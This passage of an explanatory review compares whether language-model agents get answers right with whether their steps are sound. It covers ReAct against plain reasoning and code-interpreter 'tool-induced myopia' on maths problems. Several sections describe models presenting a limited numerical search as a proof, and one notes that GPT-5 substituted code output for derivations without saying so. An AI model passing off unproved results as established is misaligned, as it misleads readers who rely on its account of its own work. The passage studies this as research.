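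The same effect complicates a debate about whether agents become more or less likely to fail as a task goes on. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a constant failure rate as a baseline, measured per minute that a human would need for the task. He later concluded in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that the rate probably falls, because a curve with a falling rate fitted the data better. But in the example with two kinds of question, the failure rate also seems to fall, from 10.5% at the first step to 3% at the eleventh, because the hard runs drop out early. The rate on each question never changes. Zhao proves that curves of success against task length cannot rule out a constant or even a rising rate within each task.

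Agents can also repair their errors. *ReflectPO* (2026) used a judge model to find errors in runs by Qwen3-8B on two benchmarks of multi-turn tool use. At least one error occurred in 79% of runs on one benchmark and 96% on the other. The agent later recovered from 18.7% of its erroneous steps, and it corrected every error in 14.2% of the runs that had any. For this small model, repairs made up for only a modest part of the damage, but in principle they could do much more. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a model that uses invented rates, in which 3% of steps introduce an error. If the agent never recovers, about 5% of runs are free of error at step 100. If it has a 25% chance of recovering at each step, about 60% are. The result therefore depends heavily on whether the agent's checks find and fix errors.

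When extra steps lower *s* and nothing raises *a* or *b* enough, accuracy falls too. *Less Is More* (2026) compared ways of using a language model to answer questions about program code. With Qwen 72B, an agent with tools got 25.0% of results right, while an approach without the agent loop got 58.3%, and the agent solved no task that the other approach failed. The paper suggests compounding errors as the cause, since the agent took 4.8 steps on average and 90% accuracy per step would give a success rate of roughly 59%. But 59% of the other approach's accuracy is about 34%, so compounding alone would explain the agent's 25% only if step accuracy were about 84%. The study did not isolate the effect of compounding experimentally.

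### When the split should disappear

If unsound runs never succeed, *b* is zero and accuracy is *s* × *a*, which can't exceed the share of sound runs. In the invented example, the agent would get 45 answers right and plain reasoning 48. A method with fewer sound runs could still be more accurate if those runs were right more often, but if sound runs are almost always right under both methods, accuracy and soundness have to rise and fall together.

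*b* should be close to zero when the answer depends on every intermediate step, there are many possible answers, and the agent can't look up the answer directly. An error then changes the result, and the changed result is unlikely to match the reference by chance. A random guess is right 25% of the time with four equally likely answers, but only 0.1% of the time with a thousand.

A final answer doesn't always depend on every step. One procedure from Panda and colleagues computes five values from the inputs 8 and 7, but the fourth value doesn't affect the final answer, so a model can get it wrong and still correctly return 8. In procedures where each step had to use the result just before it, accuracy was 5.2 percentage points higher than the share of runs with every step correct. The gap grew to 12.6 points when a step could use either of the last two results, which left some results unused.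 This fits the prediction, although the gap narrowed again when steps could use even earlier results and accuracy itself fell.

Closing off shortcuts should also narrow the gap between how often the answer is right and how often the process is. *Demystifying deep search* masks its source texts so that an agent can't pick up an answer from a chance mention. On BrowseComp+, a benchmark of hard web-research questions, *From Crawled to Published* found that guessing never produced a right answer and that correctness closely followed how much of the relevant evidence the search had found.

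Results from coding agents suggest that the task may affect how often a poor process produces a correct answer. *AgentLens* (2026) examined "Lucky Passes", runs in which an agent's code is correct but its process scores poorly. These made up between 0.5% and 23.2% of successful runs, depending on the model, and ten tasks accounted for 63.1% of all Lucky Passes. However, the score penalises wasted steps, so some of these runs may have been inefficient rather than unsound.

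### Two tasks with long manuals

*Tasks over Application Manuals* (Soni, Murtaza and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark based on two jobs that require following long written procedures. In clinical coding (1,000 cases), the agent reads a hospital discharge summary and must list the exact set of diagnosis codes that the US coding manual requires. In federal sentencing (200 cases), it reads the facts of a criminal case and must calculate the offense level, a number that helps determine the sentence.

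Soni and colleagues tested GPT-5, OpenAI's main model of 2025, in four setups. Single-pass retrieval searched the manual once for passages, while agentic retrieval could search again. The ReAct agent browsed the manual with specialised tools. The agent harness used the same tools but divided the work among a series of agents.

| Method | Coding: exact set | Coding: precision | Coding: recall | Coding: main diagnosis | Sentencing: exact level | Sentencing: average error |
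|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-pass retrieval | 1% | 52% | 33% | 42.7% | 7.5% | 2.87 levels |
| Agentic retrieval | 1% | 59% | 37% | 45.7% | 11% | 2.80 levels |
| ReAct | 1% | 58.9% | 26.8% | 20% | 15.5% | 3.04 levels |
| Agent harness | 0.7% | 59.9% | 27.4% | 50.1% | 14.5% | 2.34 levels |

Precision is the share of listed codes that were correct, and recall is the share of required codes that the method found. ReAct's sentencing results show how a method can hit the exact level most often and still have the largest average error. Its lead in exact answers over the harness was two cases out of 200, however, and the harness lost 35 cases because a content filter blocked its responses.

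In clinical coding, accuracy should seldom rise while the process gets worse, because an agent that misses a rule is unlikely to reach the right set of codes by luck. The manual has 34,502 codes at its most specific level, and a case needs about 13 on average, which allows more than 10<sup>49</sup> combinations. Most are medically absurd, but a lucky match is unlikely even among the plausible ones. The number of possible answers also depends partly on what the researcher chooses to score, and a lucky answer is much more likely when only the main diagnosis counts. The harness got the main diagnosis right in half of the cases but the full set in fewer than one in a hundred.

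The sentencing procedure is also long, but the reference levels only range from 2 to 43, and errors can cancel. In one worked case, a defendant faces a fraud count at level 30 and a marijuana count at level 29. The correct procedure combines them into level 32 and subtracts 3 because the defendant accepted responsibility, which gives 29. An agent that looked only at the marijuana count and stopped would also answer 29. *b* is therefore likely to be higher in sentencing than in coding.

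The results are compatible with that but can't confirm it. Exact scores could be low because GPT-5 rarely followed the manual correctly or because the reference answers were sometimes debatable. Soni and colleagues acknowledge that human coders can disagree, which would lower *a*. They also did not test the model without the manual, so there is no plain-reasoning baseline.

They did examine 50 failed ReAct runs, half from each task. In 38 of them, the first visible problem was an inconsistency in the overall procedure. Among these coding runs, the agent usually chose a wrong term or family of codes early, then worked coherently within the wrong part of the manual. Another 7 runs stopped too soon, and 5 missed a required element such as a mandatory reduction. But failed runs alone can't show how often an unsound run succeeds. To estimate *b* for sentencing, someone would have to check the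 31 cases that ReAct got right for the same faults.

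## Does ReAct score below plain reasoning on its steps?

Outside work on code interpreters, very few studies have run the same model on the same questions with and without search and checked the steps as well as the answers. The 2022 ReAct study checked steps by hand on one task, and two benchmarks from 2026 count how many of the required intermediate results each method gets right. ReAct did not produce both more right answers and worse steps in any of the three. Most other comparisons score only the answers.

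### The hand-labelled runs of 2022

Yao and colleagues tested PaLM-540B, a large Google model of the time, on HotpotQA and FEVER. HotpotQA questions require combining facts from two or more Wikipedia pages. In FEVER, the task is to say whether Wikipedia supports a claim, refutes it or doesn't settle it. The model received only the question or claim, so without tools it had to rely on memory.

| Method | HotpotQA | FEVER |
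|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 28.7% | 57.1% |
| Plain reasoning | 29.4% | 56.3% |
| Tool calls without written thoughts | 25.7% | 58.9% |
| ReAct | 27.4% | 60.9% |
| Plain reasoning, majority of 21 attempts | 33.4% | 60.4% |
| ReAct, with the majority vote as fallback | 35.1% | 62.0% |
| Majority vote, with ReAct as fallback | 34.2% | 64.6% |

ReAct beat a single attempt at plain reasoning by 4.6 points on FEVER, where a true claim and a false one may differ in a small detail, but trailed it by 2 points on HotpotQA. The best results came from combining ReAct with a majority vote over several plain-reasoning solutions. One combination used the vote when ReAct failed to finish within a set number of steps. The other used ReAct when fewer than half of the plain-reasoning solutions agreed on an answer.

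Yao and colleagues sampled 50 runs with right answers and 50 with wrong answers from each method, then labelled them by hand to find out why the methods differed on HotpotQA. The last two columns of this table combine the percentages from that labelling with the accuracy scores to estimate how common each kind of run was overall.

| Kind of run | ReAct, within its group | Plain reasoning, within its group | ReAct, all runs | Plain reasoning, all runs |
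|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, with correct reasoning and facts | 94% | 86% | 26% | 25% |
| Right, with invented reasoning or facts | 6% | 14% | 2% | 4% |
| Wrong, reasoning error | 47% | 16% | 34% | 11% |
| Wrong, invented reasoning or facts | 0% | 56% | 0% | 40% |
| Wrong, search found nothing useful | 23% | – | 17% | – |
| Marked wrong only because of wording | 29% | 28% | 21% | 20% |

How ReAct compares with plain reasoning depends on which faults are counted. ReAct's failures involved bad reasoning three times as often, but ReAct almost eliminated invented facts. Counting both kinds of fault, about 36% of all ReAct runs were faulty, compared with 55% for plain reasoning. If a fruitless search also counts as a fault, ReAct's figure rises to about 52% and most of the difference disappears.

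The labels may also understate how often plain reasoning made logical errors. Each failed run seems to have had one label, so a run with both an invented fact and a bad inference could count only as an invention. But ReAct had its own reasoning problem, often getting stuck repeating the same thought and action. Yao and colleagues also found that a search that returned nothing useful tended to derail the reasoning that followed.

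On HotpotQA, ReAct was slightly less accurate than plain reasoning, but its process was probably sounder, which is the reverse of the pattern in question. Both methods reached a right answer by sound steps in about a quarter of runs. Plain reasoning had a small lead because it reached more right answers using invented material. There were only 7 such runs out of 50 for plain reasoning and 3 out of 50 for ReAct, so the difference could easily be chance.

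Retrieved text also gives a reviewer something to check. In *Reasoning Court* (2025), a judge model reads the full runs of competing agents and either picks an answer or writes a new one. When the judge read plain reasoning instead of ReAct runs, the system matched the reference answer on only 36.4% of questions in HotpotQA and 10.2% in MuSiQue, both multi-step question sets. The paper attributes these low scores to the lack of retrieved evidence. Retrieved evidence makes ReAct's runs easier to judge, but it doesn't necessarily make their steps more correct.

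It isn't clear how much ReAct's written thoughts contribute to its results. In *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024) tested prompts on AlfWorld, a text game about household chores. When they changed the worked examples in the prompt so that all the thoughts came before any action, GPT-4's success rate rose from 23.3% to 43.3%. Two other models also improved, while Claude Opus fell from 56.6% to 50%. Replacing the thoughts in the examples with empty encouragement raised GPT-4 to 36.6% but cut Claude Opus to 30%. The models still acted in the game under every prompt, so this was not a test of plain reasoning. But the results suggest that scoring the quality of an agent's thoughts may do little to explain why it succeeded.

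### Two benchmarks in which both scores rose

*VisSearch-Bench* (Wu, Nie and colleagues, 2026) provides the most recent paired results. Its 204 tasks require linking pictures to facts on the web, such as finding every work in a catalogue that meets some visual condition. Seven models attempted the tasks twice, once from the question and its images alone, and once as ReAct agents that could search for text and images, read pages and crop pictures. The process score is the share of required intermediate results that a model reports correctly.

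| Model | Answers right, direct | Answers right, ReAct | Process score, direct | Process score, ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B | 1.0% | 7.4% | 9.6% | 23.3% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 1.96% | 15.69% | 12.72% | 32.43% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 3.9% | 20.1% | 8.7% | 22.3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 2.5% | 21.1% | 6.4% | 33.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 2.0% | 22.6% | 12.9% | 39.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.4% | 25.5% | 22.6% | 49.5% |
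| Kimi-K3 | 5.9% | 26.5% | 10.2% | 38.6% |

Both scores rose for every model. *BrowseComp-V³* (2026) also reports increases in both scores for nine models on 300 questions that combine images and web research. With tools, GPT-5.2's success rate rose from 6.0% to 36.0%, and its process score, here the share of sub-goals it reached, rose from 25.0% to 57.7%. Claude Sonnet 4.5's success rate rose from 4.0% to 22.7%, and its process score from 25.7% to 54.2%.

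Search therefore doesn't always lower a model's process score. However, both benchmarks were very likely to produce this result because their designers chose questions that a model could not answer from memory. Without tools, a model misses most of the intermediate results, however well it reasons, because it can't look them up. Both benchmarks also use direct answering as the baseline, with no instruction to reason step by step, although some of the models may reason before answering anyway.

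The bigger limitation is that neither score measures whether the steps are valid. Wu, Nie and colleagues give two runs the same score if the runs report the same intermediate results, however they reached them. Suppose the viaduct question had two required results, the engineer's name and his country. The lucky run would get full marks, even though it took the country from a page about a different Josef Pichler. If the birthplace were a third required result, the run would lose a mark for giving Linz instead of Graz, but only because the two men were born in different towns.

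Even so, the success rate and the process score sometimes diverge. As a ReAct agent, GLM-5.3-Flash solved more tasks than Qwen3.5-397B but got fewer intermediate results right. On tasks about telling similar-looking objects apart, Qwen3.5-397B solved 11 of 34, but its process score was equivalent to 10 tasks with every intermediate result correct, so at least one of its right answers came with a wrong or missing intermediate result. In *BrowseComp-V³*, tools raised Qwen3-VL-235B's success rate on technology questions from 4% to 14%, while its process score hardly moved, from 35.4% to 35.9%. That category has about 50 questions, so the gain is about five right answers, and a table with dozens of such cells may contain one result like this by chance.

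### When the model already has the facts

Comparisons that score only answers show how much it matters whether plain reasoning has the facts it needs. *ProtStructQA* (2026) asks about the structure of proteins, which small models are unlikely to have memorized. ReAct beat plain reasoning there by about 15 to 54 points, depending on the model and the type of question. In the most lopsided comparison, ReAct correctly answered 3,223 questions that plain reasoning got wrong, and there were no questions that only plain reasoning got right.

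However, ReAct lowered accuracy on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. *AgenticRag-R1* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B answered 84% of the questions correctly on its own and 79% with ReAct. The model evidently already had most of the medical knowledge it needed, so the ReAct loop could add little and introduced new chances for error.

Stronger models may ignore tools they don't need. *TOOLMATH* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gave models maths problems along with small programs for carrying out the steps. GPT-5 called a tool on only 3.9% of problems and got 99.2% right. With irrelevant tools in place of the useful ones, it got 99.0% right. Claude 4.6 called tools on 65.6% of problems when it had the useful ones and 15.2% when it had the irrelevant ones, but its accuracy fell only from 98.4% to 97.8%. With accuracy this close to 100%, tools can't raise it much, whatever effect they have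 on the steps.

Fact-checking against a table is a useful way to compare ReAct with plain reasoning because both methods are given the evidence. *Analyzing LLM Instruction Optimization for Tabular Fact Verification* (Du, Hong and colleagues, 2026) asked models whether a table supported a claim, refuted it or lacked enough information to decide. The ReAct agent could also query the table in SQL, a database language. On 50 claims from SciTab, a dataset drawn from computer science papers, Qwen3-32B got 78% right with ReAct and 70% with plain reasoning.

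Du and colleagues attribute ReAct's advantage to checking claims part by part. A claim that one method outperforms another may involve several numbers, and plain reasoning often reached a verdict without combining all the comparisons. It also misread some of the measures, treating a lower error rate as a worse result. This accounted for four of the six claims that only ReAct got right. Here the tool calls verified the claims, since a query about one part could show that the whole claim was false.

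The 8-point lead is weak evidence because it comes from six claims that only ReAct got right and two that only plain reasoning got right. On the full test set of 429 claims, with the same procedure for improving the instructions, plain reasoning scored 68.8% and ReAct 61.5%. With the original instructions, plain reasoning also led on SciTab for all six models in the study. On TabFact, where the tables come from Wikipedia, ReAct led for four of the six. Checking claims part by part can explain some of ReAct's successes, but it did not make ReAct more accurate than plain reasoning on SciTab overall.

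The tool records from SciTab suggest one reason. With the original instructions, the Qwen3-32B agent called a tool on 90% of claims, but only 42% of the calls ran successfully. One automatic method of rewriting the instructions lowered the success rate to 12%, yet accuracy stayed about the same (62.0%, compared with 61.5% before), presumably because the model could still read the table in its prompt. With another method, the agent used tools on only 35.4% of claims, wrote a third more reasoning about the table, and reached its highest accuracy, 66.2%.

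Du and colleagues also examined 20 of the agent's wrong answers and found reasoning errors in 9. With complex claims, the agent often focused on one part and neglected the rest. Splitting a claim into parts therefore helped when the agent checked them all, but misled it when it stopped early. They didn't count errors in plain reasoning by the same rules, so the study doesn't show which method had better steps.

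### When more searching lowers accuracy

An agent can also find the right evidence and then fail to use it. *TAEC* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied ReAct with Gemini 3.5 Flash on questions about collections of page images. Among runs in which the agent had retrieved a page that annotators had marked as evidence for the answer, 91.7% ended in a correct answer when the agent made two searches, 63.8% when it made six to eight, and 52.0% when it made nine or more.

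Accuracy may fall as searches increase because harder questions take more searches. When Wu, Wang and colleagues considered only questions where a marked page was among the first five that the agent retrieved, the drop was even steeper, from 96.0% with one search to 39.2% with nine or more. Difficulty could still explain this, because a page can be easy to find but hard to interpret. Two other tests are more informative because they kept the questions fixed. In the first, adding 32,000 tokens of neutral text to a related agent's context lowered its accuracy, even though the retrieved pages stayed the same. In the second, ReAct did worse than a system that searched only once in some comparisons, although Kimi-K3 gained 10.2 points from ReAct on the SlideVQA questions that involved longer searches.

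The baseline here is a single search rather than plain reasoning, and nobody scored the steps. But an agent that has the right page and still answers wrongly has probably misread the page, lost track of it or drawn a bad inference, so worse steps most likely led to the worse answers in these runs.

*Retrieval-Infused Reasoning Sandbox* (2026) describes one way this can happen. Models given documents often abandoned a line of reasoning that would have worked from memory alone, then failed to build a reliable new one from the documents. These models were not running a ReAct loop, but an agent can face the same problem when it reads a new page.

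How an agent searches may matter more than how much it searches. *GSM-AGENT* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) hid each fact from grade-school maths problems in a separate document, so an agent saw only the question and had to search for the numbers. GPT-5 got 66.8% right as a ReAct agent, about 33 points less than when it had all the documents in its prompt. DeepSeek-V3's accuracy fell by up to 80 points, and it averaged less than one tool call per problem. The arithmetic was the same in both versions, so the loss came from having to find the facts and decide when to stop looking.

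Zhu and colleagues grouped the documents by topic and labelled each search as a first visit to a group, a further search within it, or a return after looking elsewhere. Models that returned to earlier groups more often tended to be more accurate. Stronger models could simply do both, but giving agents a tool that encouraged them to go back also improved their results more than forcing them to make extra searches did. An agent may go back to look for a number it missed the first time, so returning can fix an omission without being verification.

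### Right answers without the evidence

The same experiment provides some of the clearest evidence that searching agents can answer correctly without finding all the relevant documents. GPT-5 found all of them in 52% of tasks but answered 66.8% of all tasks correctly. Even if it was right every time it found them all, it also answered about 15% of all tasks correctly with at least one document missing, which is more than a fifth of its correct answers. Claude Sonnet 4 found all the documents in 42% of tasks and answered 56% correctly. Accuracy was higher than the rate of complete searches for all 12 models.

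Some of these answers may have been justified, if the missing document contained a fact that the calculation did not need. Others may have been correct but unsupported, if the model guessed a plausible number or remembered the original problem from the public GSM8K set.

*DeReAct* (2026) checked more directly whether evidence supported an agent's successes. It compares ReAct with a modified agent whose steps can be vetoed by a separate component. With Claude Opus, ReAct succeeded on 15.6% of the attempts that the modified agent failed on GAIA, a set of questions that require several steps and tools. Only 20.0% of those successes were grounded in evidence. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, ReAct succeeded on 17.8% of such attempts, and 61.9% of those successes were grounded. *DeReAct* attributes some of the ungrounded successes to early answers that were guesses or had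 weak support. Lucky answers are probably more common among these successes than among ReAct's successes in general, because the modified agent had failed on the same attempts.

Both results show that *b*, the share of unsound runs that end in a right answer, can be well above zero for agents that search. But because they cover only ReAct, they don't show that such agents have fewer sound runs than plain reasoning, which the pattern also requires.

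Retrieval could plausibly improve an agent's answers while making its steps less correct, but no direct comparison has shown this. Searching tends to improve both answers and intermediate results when the model lacks the facts, but it can make answers worse when the model already has them, as on MedQA and SciTab. Better answers with worse steps are most likely between these cases, when a search turns up a plausible answer, the agent accepts it without testing it, and there are so few possible answers that an untested one is right fairly often. FEVER fits that description quite well. It has only three possible answers, and ReAct was clearly more accurate on it than a single attempt at plain reasoning, but Yao and colleagues labelled only their HotpotQA runs.

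## What happens to the reasoning when a code tool supplies the answer?

The best evidence that a tool can improve a model's answers while weakening its reasoning comes from mathematics. In November 2025, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues released a study of seven models that attempted the same competition problems with and without a code interpreter, a tool that runs the Python code a model writes and returns the output. On average, the models got more answers right with the tool, but their solutions left out more of the reasoning. The researchers call this *tool-induced myopia*, meaning that access to a tool narrows a model's reasoning to what the tool can compute. Using code for an exact calculation doesn't count as myopia if the solution also contains the necessary argument.

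### How a search takes the place of a proof

The study's main example comes from the 2017 USA Mathematical Olympiad. The task is to find the minimum of

*a*/(*b*³ + 4) + *b*/(*c*³ + 4) + *c*/(*d*³ + 4) + *d*/(*a*³ + 4),

where *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* are non-negative and add up to 4. The answer is 2/3.

In the solution with the code tool, the model first tried two simple cases. The sum is 1 if one variable is 4 and the other three are 0, and 0.8 if all four are 1. The model then found a sum of 2/3 through a numerical check. It tried other patterns and random values, found nothing smaller, and concluded that 2/3 was the global minimum.

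The search does show that the sum can be as low as 2/3, since *a* = *b* = 2 and *c* = *d* = 0 gives 2/12 + 2/4. It can't show that the sum never goes lower, because there are infinitely many combinations and the code tried only some of them. A proof has to cover them all. The one on the maths site Random Math goes like this:

1. *b*³ + 4 is at least 3*b*². This follows from the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means, applied to *b*³/2, *b*³/2 and 4.
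2. Therefore *a*/(*b*³ + 4) is at least *a*/4 − *ab*/12, and the other three terms have similar bounds.
3. Adding the four bounds shows that the whole sum is at least 1 − (*ab* + *bc* + *cd* + *da*)/12.
4. The expression in brackets equals (*a* + *c*)(*b* + *d*). Two numbers that add up to 4 have a product of at most 4, so the sum is at least 1 − 4/12 = 2/3.

The solution with the tool contains none of this. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues contrast it with the same model's solution without the tool, which used calculus to find a candidate inside the region and then examined the boundary, where at least one variable is zero. This plan is better because it tries to cover every case. But the solution without the tool also has a gap, at least in the shortened form they print, because it identifies the only symmetric critical point without ruling out asymmetric ones.

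In another example, Gemini-2.5-Flash had to find every set of six consecutive positive integers that can be split into three pairs so that the products of two pairs add up to the product of the third. Its algebra covered only the case where the two largest numbers make up the third pair, which gave one set, 6 to 11. It then ran a script that found two more, 1 to 6 and 2 to 7. These three sets are the complete answer, so the solution would have been wrong without the code. However, the script could test only a limited range of starting numbers, and the model did not supply the single inequality needed to rule out the rest. It wrote that the result "strongly suggests these are the only solutions".

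If the set starts at *n*, no pair has a product above (*n* + 4)(*n* + 5), and the products of any two pairs add up to at least *n*(*n* + 3) + (*n* + 1)(*n* + 2). Art of Problem Solving's *2017 JBMO Problems/Problem 1* shows that the second expression exceeds the first once *n* is above 6, so a script that checks the first six starting numbers would settle the question. Gemini had already set these two expressions equal to get *n* = 6, but it never used them as a bound.

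A model may also stop once it has a plausible number. o4-mini was asked how many squares of a 7 × 7 board a chess king can visit without repeating one. The king starts in the top-left corner and can't move straight up or down. o4-mini tried to find an upper limit but got only the useless statement that a full tour needs at least 7 moves. It then asserted that a sharper count gives 43 squares and that a computer search could find such a path. The answer is right, but o4-mini left out the short proof of the upper limit. Every move takes the king to a neighbouring column, so its path alternates between odd and even columns. The three even columns have 21 squares, so the path can include at most 22 squares in odd columns, or 43 in all.

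Models can mistake a few cases for a proof even without tools. The grading guide for *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), a large collection of proofs written by language models, lists "overgeneralization" from specific cases as a fault. But with code, a model can quickly try thousands of cases, which makes the unproved conclusion more convincing and more likely to be right.

Some models do the reasoning themselves and use code only at the end. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) describes Qwen3-235B-Thinking using Python to confirm its own working. This preserves the reasoning, but the code can repeat its mistakes. In an example from *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3-30B-Thinking derived 75.625 for a counting problem, although a count has to be a whole number. Its only Python call used the same faulty assumptions and rounded the result down, so the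 model answered 75 instead of the correct 88.

### The PyMath results

Fatahi Bayat and colleagues built PyMath, a set of 1,679 problems from four existing collections, and used 1,000 for evaluation and the rest for training. GPT-5 selected problems that code would help with but not fully solve, because these offer the most room for a shortcut. Two of the researchers labelled a sample of 40 candidate problems by hand, and both agreed with 76.2% of GPT-5's selections in it, so some of the problems in PyMath may not fit that description.

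Each model could decide when to run code. GPT-5 judged whether the final answers were correct, which steps of a reference solution were missing, and which of two solutions had fewer errors. A process reward model trained on maths scored the steps. All three process measures cover only solutions with correct final answers. In the table, arrows run from the result without the tool to the result with it.

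| Model | Problems where it ran code | Answers right | Reference steps missing | Comparisons won with the tool | Step score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 16.4% | 30.0% → 28.7% | 45.7% → 49.9% | 41.4% | 93.0 → 88.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 25.9% | 24.6% → 27.0% | 48.1% → 49.9% | 45.6% | 88.6 → 85.9 |
| o4-mini | 60.7% | 45.1% → 64.4% | 45.5% → 47.6% | 50.9% | 73.6 → 67.9 |
| GPT-5 | 73.7% | 67.5% → 71.9% | 38.8% → 43.8% | 44.0% | 57.5 → 50.2 |
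| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 14.3% | 24.3% → 25.1% | 54.2% → 56.6% | 47.3% | 65.0 → 68.5 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 40.0% | 45.4% → 45.7% | 40.2% → 40.9% | 45.4% | 81.5 → 78.8 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 99.8% | 28.0% → 40.5% | 50.9% → 52.8% | 58.6% | 77.9 → 57.8 |
| Average | 47.3% | 37.8% → 43.3% | 46.2% → 48.8% | 47.6% | 76.7 → 71.1 |

With the code tool, accuracy rose by 5.5 points on average, and all three process measures got worse. Solutions without the tool won 52.4% of comparisons against solutions with it. But only GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini-2.5-Flash became more accurate while getting worse on all three process measures. GPT-5 is the clearest case, while Gemini-2.5-Flash gained only three correct answers in 1,000. GPT-4.1-mini became less accurate with the tool, and Gemini-2.0-Flash's step score rose.

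o4-mini and Claude Opus 4, the two models whose solutions won more comparisons with the tool than without it, also gained the most accuracy, accounting for more than four-fifths of the total gain. The other five models gained only 1.3 points on average, and their solutions with the tool won 44.7% of comparisons. The study's summary pairs o4-mini's accuracy gain of "up to" 19.3 points with GPT-4.1-mini's result that solutions without tools win "up to 41.5% more often". That 41.5% is the relative difference between win rates of 58.6% and 41.4%, a lead of about 17 points.

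o4-mini and Claude Opus 4 do fit the pattern on missing steps and step scores. For Claude, though, the measures conflict sharply. GPT-5 preferred its solutions with the tool 58.6% of the time, while its step score fell by 20.1 points, which is more than half of the total decline across the seven models. Claude ran code on nearly every problem, so the scorer may have been reacting to an unfamiliar kind of text. *ToolPRMBench* (2026) found that many process reward models trained for maths or web navigation struggled to exceed 55% accuracy when judging steps with tools. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues did test their scorer by deleting up to 20% of the steps at random, and its verdicts on the two versions of a solution still agreed 81% of the time. But that test doesn't show whether the scorer treats solutions full of code fairly.

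### More tool calls and different errors

For most models, the reasoning looked worse in solutions with more tool calls. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues grouped the solutions by whether they had 0–3, 4–7, 8–11 or 12 or more calls. As the number of calls rose, the version without the tool won more of the comparisons, and the solutions omitted more reference steps and had lower step scores. Some of these trends reversed in the last group, which contained few solutions. The length and complexity of the code had no consistent relationship with the number of missing steps.

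Harder problems probably take more calls, and they may also have longer reference solutions with more steps to miss. The study didn't vary the number of calls on a fixed set of problems, so it can't separate the effect of more calls from the effect of harder problems. The evidence across models is mixed. The models that ran code on the most problems generally had the largest drops in step score, but Claude, which used the tool most, won the most comparisons with it.

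GPT-5 also labelled the kinds of error in each solution. This analysis covers only problems that a model answered correctly both with and without the tool, according to the first version of the study by Fatahi Bayat and colleagues. The averages in this table come from their figures for the seven models.

| Label | Models in which it became more common | Average change with the tool |
|---|---|---|
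| Logic error, such as an unjustified leap | 7 of 7 | +3.1 points |
| Unproven or wrong assumption | 6 of 7 | +3.4 points |
| Wrong strategy | 4 of 7 | −1.3 points |
| Algebra or arithmetic error | 3 of 7 | −2.4 points |
| No error | 2 of 7 | −2.1 points |

On average, errors shifted from arithmetic towards logic, as one would expect if the interpreter takes over the calculations. Logic errors rose in every model, but only by 0.1 to 6.1 points. Arithmetic errors fell less consistently, and much of the average drop came from Claude, whose rate fell by 10.3 points.

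To check whether the automatic measures were detecting real myopia, two of the researchers read 70 solutions, ten from each model. They started with solutions that had a right answer but in which the process reward model had flagged an error and GPT-5 had preferred the version without the tool, then took those with the most missing steps. They found myopia in 38 of them (54.3%), so almost half didn't have it, even though the researchers had looked where it was most likely. Because of that selection, the figure can't be used to estimate how common myopia is. The researchers also didn't read comparable solutions written without the tool, so the audit can't show how often the same gaps appear without it.

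Weaker models often used phrases such as "one numerically finds" or "systematic checks show", which revealed that they had substituted code output for a derivation. GPT-5 tended to make the same substitution without mentioning it, so a reader would find the gap harder to spot in its finished solutions.

### Does the tool cause the weaker reasoning?

The process measures cover only right answers, so the results with the tool probably include harder problems. o4-mini solved 644 of the 1,000 problems with the tool and 451 without it, so at least 30% of its right answers with the tool were to problems it had failed on its own. The tool could also have added poorly argued right answers without weakening the reasoning behind any others. For example, if a model went from 38 right answers, 20 of them soundly argued, to 43 right answers, 21 of them soundly argued, the share with sound arguments would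 fall from 53% to 49% even though the number had risen.

The head-to-head comparisons and the error labels largely avoid this difficulty because they compare solutions to the same problems. Plain reasoning still does better on both, on average, so harder problems can't explain the whole effect. But the differences are modest, at 4.8 points for the comparisons and 2.1 points for solutions without errors.

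It is less clear that running code itself weakens the reasoning. GPT-4.1-mini ran code on only 16.4% of problems, yet the version with the tool won just 41.4% of comparisons against the version without it. If the two versions had been evenly matched on problems where the model ran no code, the tool version would have won 41.8% of comparisons even if it had lost every time it ran code. Running code can therefore hardly explain all of the losses, unless the model ran code much more often on the problems it got right.

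Just offering a tool may affect how a model reasons. When Cheng and colleagues gave Qwen3-30B-Thinking access to Python on BeyondAIME, a set of hard contest problems, its accuracy fell from 66.0% to 58.0%, even though it almost never called the tool. A smaller Qwen3 model fell from 54.3% to 50.3% while averaging 0.07 calls per run. Cheng and colleagues infer that a prompt that offers tools can disrupt these models' reasoning. Some of the decline on PyMath may have the same cause. A third condition, in which the model receives the tool's description but can't run code, would help separate the prompt's effect from that of running code.

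The use of GPT-5 as the judge is another weakness. It selected the problems, compared the solutions and labelled the errors, and it was also one of the seven models under test. Showing it the two solutions in random order doesn't guard against any preference for solutions that look like textbook proofs. *QEDBENCH* (2026) audits seven judge models against human graders on university-level proofs. PyMath's comparisons need a similar audit on a random sample, including solutions that rely heavily on code.

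The answer to many of the problems is a number, and a numerical search is a reasonable way to find it. The procedural error in the olympiad example was claiming that the search established the global minimum. If the model had instead described 2/3 as the smallest value it found and probably the minimum, the evidence would have supported that statement. But the solution would have been missing just as many steps, so its miss rate would be the same whether the model described the search accurately or presented it as a proof.

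Searching first can also be part of a sound method. *Vibe Reasoning* (2025) describes how a person guided AI models through Problem 6 of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad with general directions such as "verify with code". The workflow used Python for computation and different models for exploration and proof. It produced the right answer, 2112, and a complete proof.

A fairer test would state whether a problem needs a proof and grade the proof separately from the answer. *IMProofBench* (2025) does much of this. Models can use the mathematical software SageMath, human graders assess the main proof without knowing which model wrote it, and short follow-up questions have reference answers. Running the same models on *IMProofBench* with and without SageMath would show whether the software improves their answers while making their proofs worse.

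Fatahi Bayat and colleagues published the study in July 2026 in the proceedings of ACL, a major conference on language processing. There appears to be no independent replication yet, and all seven models date from 2025 or earlier. The results are therefore evidence of a small average decline in reasoning on problems chosen to encourage that decline, but they don't establish how large the effect is in current models.

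### Two attempted remedies

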